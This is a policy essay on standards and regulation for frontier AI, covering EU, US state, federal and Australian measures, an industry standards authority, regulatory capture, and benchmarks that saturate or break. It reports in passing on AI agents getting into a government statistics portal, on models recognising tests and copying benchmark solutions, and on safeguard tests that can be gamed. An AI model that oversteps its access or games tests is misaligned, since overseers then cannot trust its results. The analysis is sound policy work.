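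With fines at stake, developers need to know what the code's wording requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report interprets the commitment using methods lawyers apply to statutes, such as considering a term's ordinary meaning and purpose, and turns the result into a checklist.

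A company could assign all four responsibilities and still let a dangerous test continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June. But assigning them would help investigators find out afterwards who should have stopped it.

### The dispute over Europe's drafting committee

The European standards for the AI Act come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It wants the standards bodies to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and consultants to disclose their clients.

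The European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. That position was hard to reconcile with a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction*, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's monitoring of them. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the results, but not for the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, who advise on the law but don't draft standards or vote.

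The Commission also disputes that companies dominate. It cites a questionnaire in which campaign groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. A small-business association chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

These are reasonable points against the claim of outright capture, but the questionnaire can't settle whether that claim is true. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with a large AI company as a client. The complainants want to know about such ties, but the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct generally forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since an engineer whose employer pays for two days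 of drafting a week will probably shape the text more than a volunteer who attends once a month. The EU gives grants to consumer, environmental, labour and small-business groups for standards work, but the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and their cost still limit these groups' participation.

In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the court didn't decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it doesn't, because a draft has no legal effect. It also argues that releasing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

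The argument about legal effect is weak as policy, because by the time a standard has legal effect, the people it affects can no longer influence its wording. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests don't bind the Commission, though refusing one can embarrass it.

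A standard for frontier models would probably make the problem worse. Thousands of people understand quality management, but far fewer know how to measure whether a model can take over a network, and many of them work for the companies that would have to follow the standard.

### California and New York make developers keep their word

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and practices the industry agrees on. The Act doesn't require developers to follow a particular standard.

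A voluntary document can become binding when a developer commits to it in its published framework. For example, a developer might write that it will attack its own safeguards with 1,000 jailbreaks before every release, as FAR.AI does. If it then releases a model after trying only 50, California's attorney general can seek a penalty, even though the company adopted the test voluntarily.

The law's obvious weakness is that it rewards vague commitments. A developer that promises only "appropriate testing informed by leading standards" is much harder to catch in a violation than one that makes specific promises. The maximum penalty is also small for a large developer, which the law defines as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Damage to their reputation would hurt many developers more than the fine.

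*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and 11 others (2026), defends the general approach. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

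Much depends on how California implements the law. It has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports to prioritize. Ziosi and her co-authors also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. For standards, the most important choice may be how much detail to require. If the state accepted general statements, companies could meet their duty to describe their use of standards while disclosing very little. Requiring them to name each standard and version they use, and any departures from it, would at least let outsiders compare their answers.

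New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Illinois also requires audits. A developer can write one framework to satisfy all three states, but a vague framework could be enough.

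### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is a White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). The companies promised measures including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty of its own.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could arguably enforce it anyway. US law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used that ban for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A company that publicly promised an outside audit of its safety controls and never had one could be deceiving its customers in the same way.

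FTC enforcement would work best for simple promises, such as a promise to hire an auditor, because the agency could easily establish whether the company had done so. It would struggle to prove that a company's controls were inadequate, because the accord doesn't come with a technical standard for them. The FTC would also have to show that the false promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, and it can choose not to bring a case. A law about misleading customers is also poorly suited to people who were harmed by a model but never bought anything from its developer.

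### Australia's plan

Australia intends to go further than the US states. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate compulsory protections through the "Australian AI Standards". Despite their name, these would be law rather than technical standards agreed by a standards body. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier companies that want to operate in the country:

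- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce them with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The duty to allow independent evaluation is the biggest departure from SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't give anyone a right to test a model.

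The same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the incident in which OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare statistics portal, and it has accepted them all. One is to consider requiring reports, within a time limit, when an AI system misbehaves or an agent causes a cyber incident. Ordinary data breach laws might not cover such an event if the agent took no personal data.

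Much of the plan is still undecided. The government hasn't published a draft law or a start date. It hasn't defined a frontier company, and could do so by computing power, capability, revenue or something else. It also hasn't settled what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, what deadline "rapidly" implies, how evaluators will get access without exposing trade secrets, or whether directors could be personally penalized.

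Another open question is whether the government may use a company's incident report against it. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding the limits on such use. Without limits, lawyers will tell companies to report as little as the law allows, but if the limits are too generous, a company could escape punishment for serious negligence by reporting it promptly. Aviation handles a similar trade-off by protecting honest reports of mistakes but not deliberate wrongdoing, which would be a sensible starting point for AI.

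The UK has so far chosen not to impose such duties, although its prime minister committed in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems, according to AISI.

### A self-regulator or a federal agency?

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers and is funded by them. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own.

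| | Hassabis's proposal | Amodei's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A board with a majority of independent technical experts | The federal government | The three companies are setting it up |
| Government role | Backing from Washington | Full control | None planned |
| Power over a release | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Legal power to block unsafe models | Not set out |

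TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that under Hassabis's plan, developers would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception and other risks from agents. The rules would cover open and closed frontier models from any country and exempt start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Hassabis didn't explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

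In mid-September, *The Straits Times* reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI had confirmed work on a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives further details, relayed from a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Later reports of a formal launch in October lack first-hand confirmation. Meta isn't one of the companies behind the plan.

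The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the plan is less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels loses the right to do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a law requiring membership, a developer that failed the authority's tests could resign and release its model anyway.

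The authority might still gain some force if insurers, large customers and government buyers required membership. That pressure would work best on companies that sell to banks and hospitals, and worst on a developer that gives away its model weights.

Amodei's agency would have the power the authority lacks, but Congress would have to create it, and the agency would then have to hire people who can test frontier models. A law also wouldn't end the agency's reliance on the industry's knowledge. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX certification work on its behalf, and congressional investigators later criticised the resulting conflicts of interest.

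### Capture, entrenchment and antitrust

Developers know things that a regulator needs, such as how their models recognise tests, which safeguards fail first and how much a fix costs. A body they run could publish a useful test method within months. Such a body risks regulatory capture, in which the rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Stan lists Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among recent critics of leaving AI companies to police themselves.

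Companies can capture a standards committee without acting in bad faith. If three companies each test their models for two weeks before release, their engineers will sincerely think of two weeks as normal, and a committee of those engineers is unlikely to ask for ten.

Companies can deliberately sway a standards body's decisions. In the early 1980s, a manufacturer of plastic electrical conduit wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the plastic manufacturer's right to damages under antitrust law.

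The equivalent in AI could be harder to recognise. If a standard required a filter on every answer, no open-weight model could comply, because users can remove the filter. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers, but they might also be right that unfiltered models are dangerous, at least when those models have dangerous biological skills. The rule would read the same whether its drafters wanted to prevent a pandemic or remove a competitor, so critics would need to see the evidence behind it.

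A standard that limits how much a model can help an attacker would be harder to misuse in this way than one that requires a particular design. Exempting start-ups, as Hassabis proposes, would also keep compliance costs from protecting today's leading developers, at least until a start-up's models reach the frontier.

Antitrust law is another problem for a private authority. It generally allows competitors to agree on safety tests if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition, but an agreement among three leading companies to delay their releases looks more like a cartel, even if they have good reasons. Government supervision would reduce this risk, because courts have sometimes ruled out antitrust claims over conduct that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. By going ahead without federal oversight, the companies may have made it legally riskier to agree on the strictest measures.

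It would make sense for developers' engineers to help write the test methods, with their affiliations made public, and for a body accountable to voters to decide what results are good enough. EU product law divides the work similarly, although the EU's code for general-purpose AI models lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. The body that sets the required results would need its own technical staff. Otherwise, it would have to ask developers which limits are achievable, and they have a strong incentive to name limits they already meet.

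Those staff will often come from the industry or end up there. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Banning such moves would leave regulators short of people who understand the models, but waiting periods and public declarations of interest would make regulatory capture easier to spot.

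## Can standards keep pace with the models?

Standards for frontier AI will need revision, probably much more often than standards bodies are used to. ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years. According to a description of the process published by the OECD, the responsible committee can start a review sooner, and if it doesn't, ISO automatically sends its members a ballot at the five-year mark. European standards follow much the same rule, although under CEN's *Review of European Standards* the European Commission can also ask for an early review. Revising an outdated standard takes more time after the review.

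The standards process is fast enough for many subjects. SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check* reports that ISO reviewed its quality management standard, which millions of organisations use, and found that the 2015 edition was still valuable. Good ways of keeping records and handling complaints change slowly. But ISO guidance (2019) acknowledges that some fields move so quickly that experts are already looking ahead when their standard comes out.

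In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. This took 14 months, so four such tests could become saturated, one after another, between two ISO reviews.

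The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven. Even if all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would still have scored 62% on the original set, so the errors can't explain a score of 5%.

### Tests that stop working

Some tests fail because their questions are faulty. OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects, since 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the test "increasingly contaminated" because models had seen some of the material in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced as resistant to this problem.

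OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. By then, frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them to be broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, while others accepted incomplete work.

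OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passed 80% must have passed some of the broken ones by luck, through lax tests or from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Suppose a standards committee had begun drafting a rule in February that required stronger safeguards for any model that solved half the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI recommended at the time. By July, OpenAI no longer recommended the test, and the committee would barely have finished its first draft.

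The harm a flawed test does depends on what the test is for. In a capability test, a high score triggers extra duties. If the model has memorised the answers, its developer may add unnecessary safeguards, which wastes money but does little other harm. Tests that wrongly reject good answers are worse, because a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. In a safeguard test, a good result lets the developer release the model. A developer can get that result by training the model to refuse the known questions, even if it still answers slightly different ones. A standard therefore most urgently needs fresh questions for safeguard tests.

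Cybersecurity tests also become less informative over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. A blog post by the company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the model at only 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If that figure is right, the perfect score may partly reflect flaws the model had read about, and the lower score would be a better guide to how well it attacks unfamiliar software.

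### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act shows what can happen when a law relies on standards that don't exist yet. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives most of this history:

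| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With the first deadline missed, the Commission extends it to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the second deadline missed too, CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the legal duties |
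| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first harmonised standard, with the rest still in development |

The first standard arrived 41 months after the request. Slides presented to the Council of the EU attribute the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

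The emergency measures traded some of that consensus for speed. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups made their final comments. If the public consultation ended in a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual final vote and leave comments from the consultation for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

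MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that several people leading work on the standards asked for the old process back. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) relays the supporters' reply that the measures balanced urgency with transparency. The consultation remained open to everyone, but correcting a serious mistake that a commenter finds isn't much use once companies have started to rely on the first version for legal protection.

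Late standards explain much of the postponement. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also attributes the postponement to national governments' delays in setting up supervision and conformity assessment. TRT World also mentions reports of lobbying by large technology companies.

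Missing standards also don't force lawmakers to wait. The EU let the duties for general-purpose models go ahead with only a code of practice.

According to CMS, the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case they were never ready. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Companies can plan around these dates, but the duties will now begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

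### Too early or too late

The best argument for waiting is that a wrong standard can be worse than none. The first Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, included an encryption method called WEP. In 2001, researchers showed how an eavesdropper could recover the key, but by then manufacturers had built WEP into many devices. Years later, thieves stole more than 45 million card numbers from the American retailer TJX, reportedly after getting in through a shop's WEP network. A flawed AI standard could also protect the companies that follow it, because regulators and courts may accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Once auditors have learned a method and companies have paid for it, both have reason to resist changing it.

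People who want to act early can reply that the science may never settle. If a committee waits for an accepted way to measure loss of control and then takes 41 months to write the standard, developers will have released several more generations of models. Some of those models may have open weights that nobody can withdraw. In the United States, steam boilers exploded for decades before engineers agreed on a national code in the 1910s. One explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905.

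Delay has already been a problem in AI. NIST and its partner agencies published their ten practices for control incidents three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the practices were familiar from cybersecurity, so the agencies could have written much of the document earlier without new science.

Both arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a standard than to others. A rule that every company must name someone who can pause an agent is useful now and easy to change. A pass mark on a particular test may be wrong within months. Requirements for new data centres are expensive to reverse, but they also take years to carry out, so waiting for certainty could leave the model weights exposed. Karnofsky's defence of rough first versions works best for rules that are easy to correct. It also depends on somebody correcting them, which is easier for a company than for a committee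 that needs consensus.

### Keeping the goal and replacing the test

A standard can put its goal in the main text and its tests in an annex that a smaller body updates. For instance, the goal could be that a public model must not raise a novice's chance of growing a dangerous virus more than fivefold. The annex would list the tests that developers may use as evidence.

Europe did something similar with car emissions. From 2014, the Euro 6 rules limited new diesel models to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Many cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted several times as much on the road. In 2017, regulators added a road test. They kept the official limit but at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times as much in the new test, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. The new test was a clear improvement, but adopting it reopened the argument about how strict the rules should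 be.

The same would happen with AI. Whoever controls the annex can make the standard stricter or looser without changing the goal, so some power moves from the full committee to a few specialists. Developers also lose certainty, because a model that passes in March might fail a new test in June. A committee could limit both problems by requiring the specialists to publish their reasons and run the old and new tests side by side for a while.

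Somebody also has to have a new test ready. Epoch had one in mathematics, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the four other models tested solved none. The test can use unsolved problems because a computer program checks the proofs, so nobody needs to know the answers beforehand. But in biology, checking whether a model's advice works may take weeks in a laboratory, and publishing unsolved problems in weapons design would be reckless.

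The AI Act already separates broad goals from technical detail, but the detail arrived late. This separation saves time only if specialists can change a test without repeating the whole consensus process.

### Versions and expiry dates

A standards body can also number its versions and announce when each one ends, as the payment card industry does. Five card companies set up a council in 2006 to maintain a security standard for businesses that handle card data. Version 1.2, from October 2008, banned new WEP networks after March 2009 and gave businesses until the end of June 2010 to stop using existing ones.

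Shops had a strong reason to comply because they needed to accept cards. The council could also act without every shop's agreement, which made revision faster but gave the companies that set the rules more say than many of those that paid for them. Even so, the ban on WEP came seven years after researchers broke it. Versioning allows a standard to be revised quickly, but someone still has to decide to revise it.

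New versions also make results harder to compare. A customer who reads that a model meets FAR.AI's safeguards standard needs to know whether it met Version 1.0 or a stricter successor. Epoch handles this well with FrontierMath by listing what it changed and keeping the old version available.

An expiry date goes further, because the standard lapses unless somebody renews it. But people may renew it out of habit or because they have no replacement. The US government adopted an encryption standard called DES in 1977 and reviewed it roughly every five years. In 1998, campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST still renewed the standard the following year because its successor wasn't ready, but it allowed basic DES only in older systems and preferred a stronger variant. It adopted the successor, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005.

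An AI test could expire after an event instead of a fixed period. For example, it could lapse when two models score above 90%, or when an independent review finds that more than 10% of the questions are broken (both limits are invented). SWE-bench Pro would have lapsed under the second condition. Developers would get less notice than with a fixed date, and they might argue over whether the condition had been met. The standard would also have to specify which rule applies until a new test is ready, and the safest choice is to keep the stricter duties.

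### Practice first, formal standard later

The UK AI Security Institute and the US agencies have begun with best practice, which they can publish and change without a formal vote. Wi-Fi shows that this can work. After researchers broke WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, the engineers responsible for the standard started on a replacement. In 2003, a year before the full standard came out, an industry group called the Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying products that used the parts of the draft that were ready. This stopgap, called WPA, ran on much of the existing equipment. It had weaknesses, but it was far better than WEP.

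The Alliance could do this because the formal standard was already on its way and manufacturers wanted the Alliance's label on their products. Neither is true of frontier AI. Outsiders may have little chance to comment on best practice, and developers can ignore it without losing a certificate. European standards bodies at least hold a public consultation, although the European Ombudsman wants them to be more open about how they work.

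Work on a formal standard may also be delayed before it starts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed any new AI proposals that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request, until the public consultation on the requested standards is complete and the experts have dealt with the comments. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027, and the work took as long as the first standard for high-risk AI, the standard would appear in June 2030. The EU would have to keep revising its code of practice until then.
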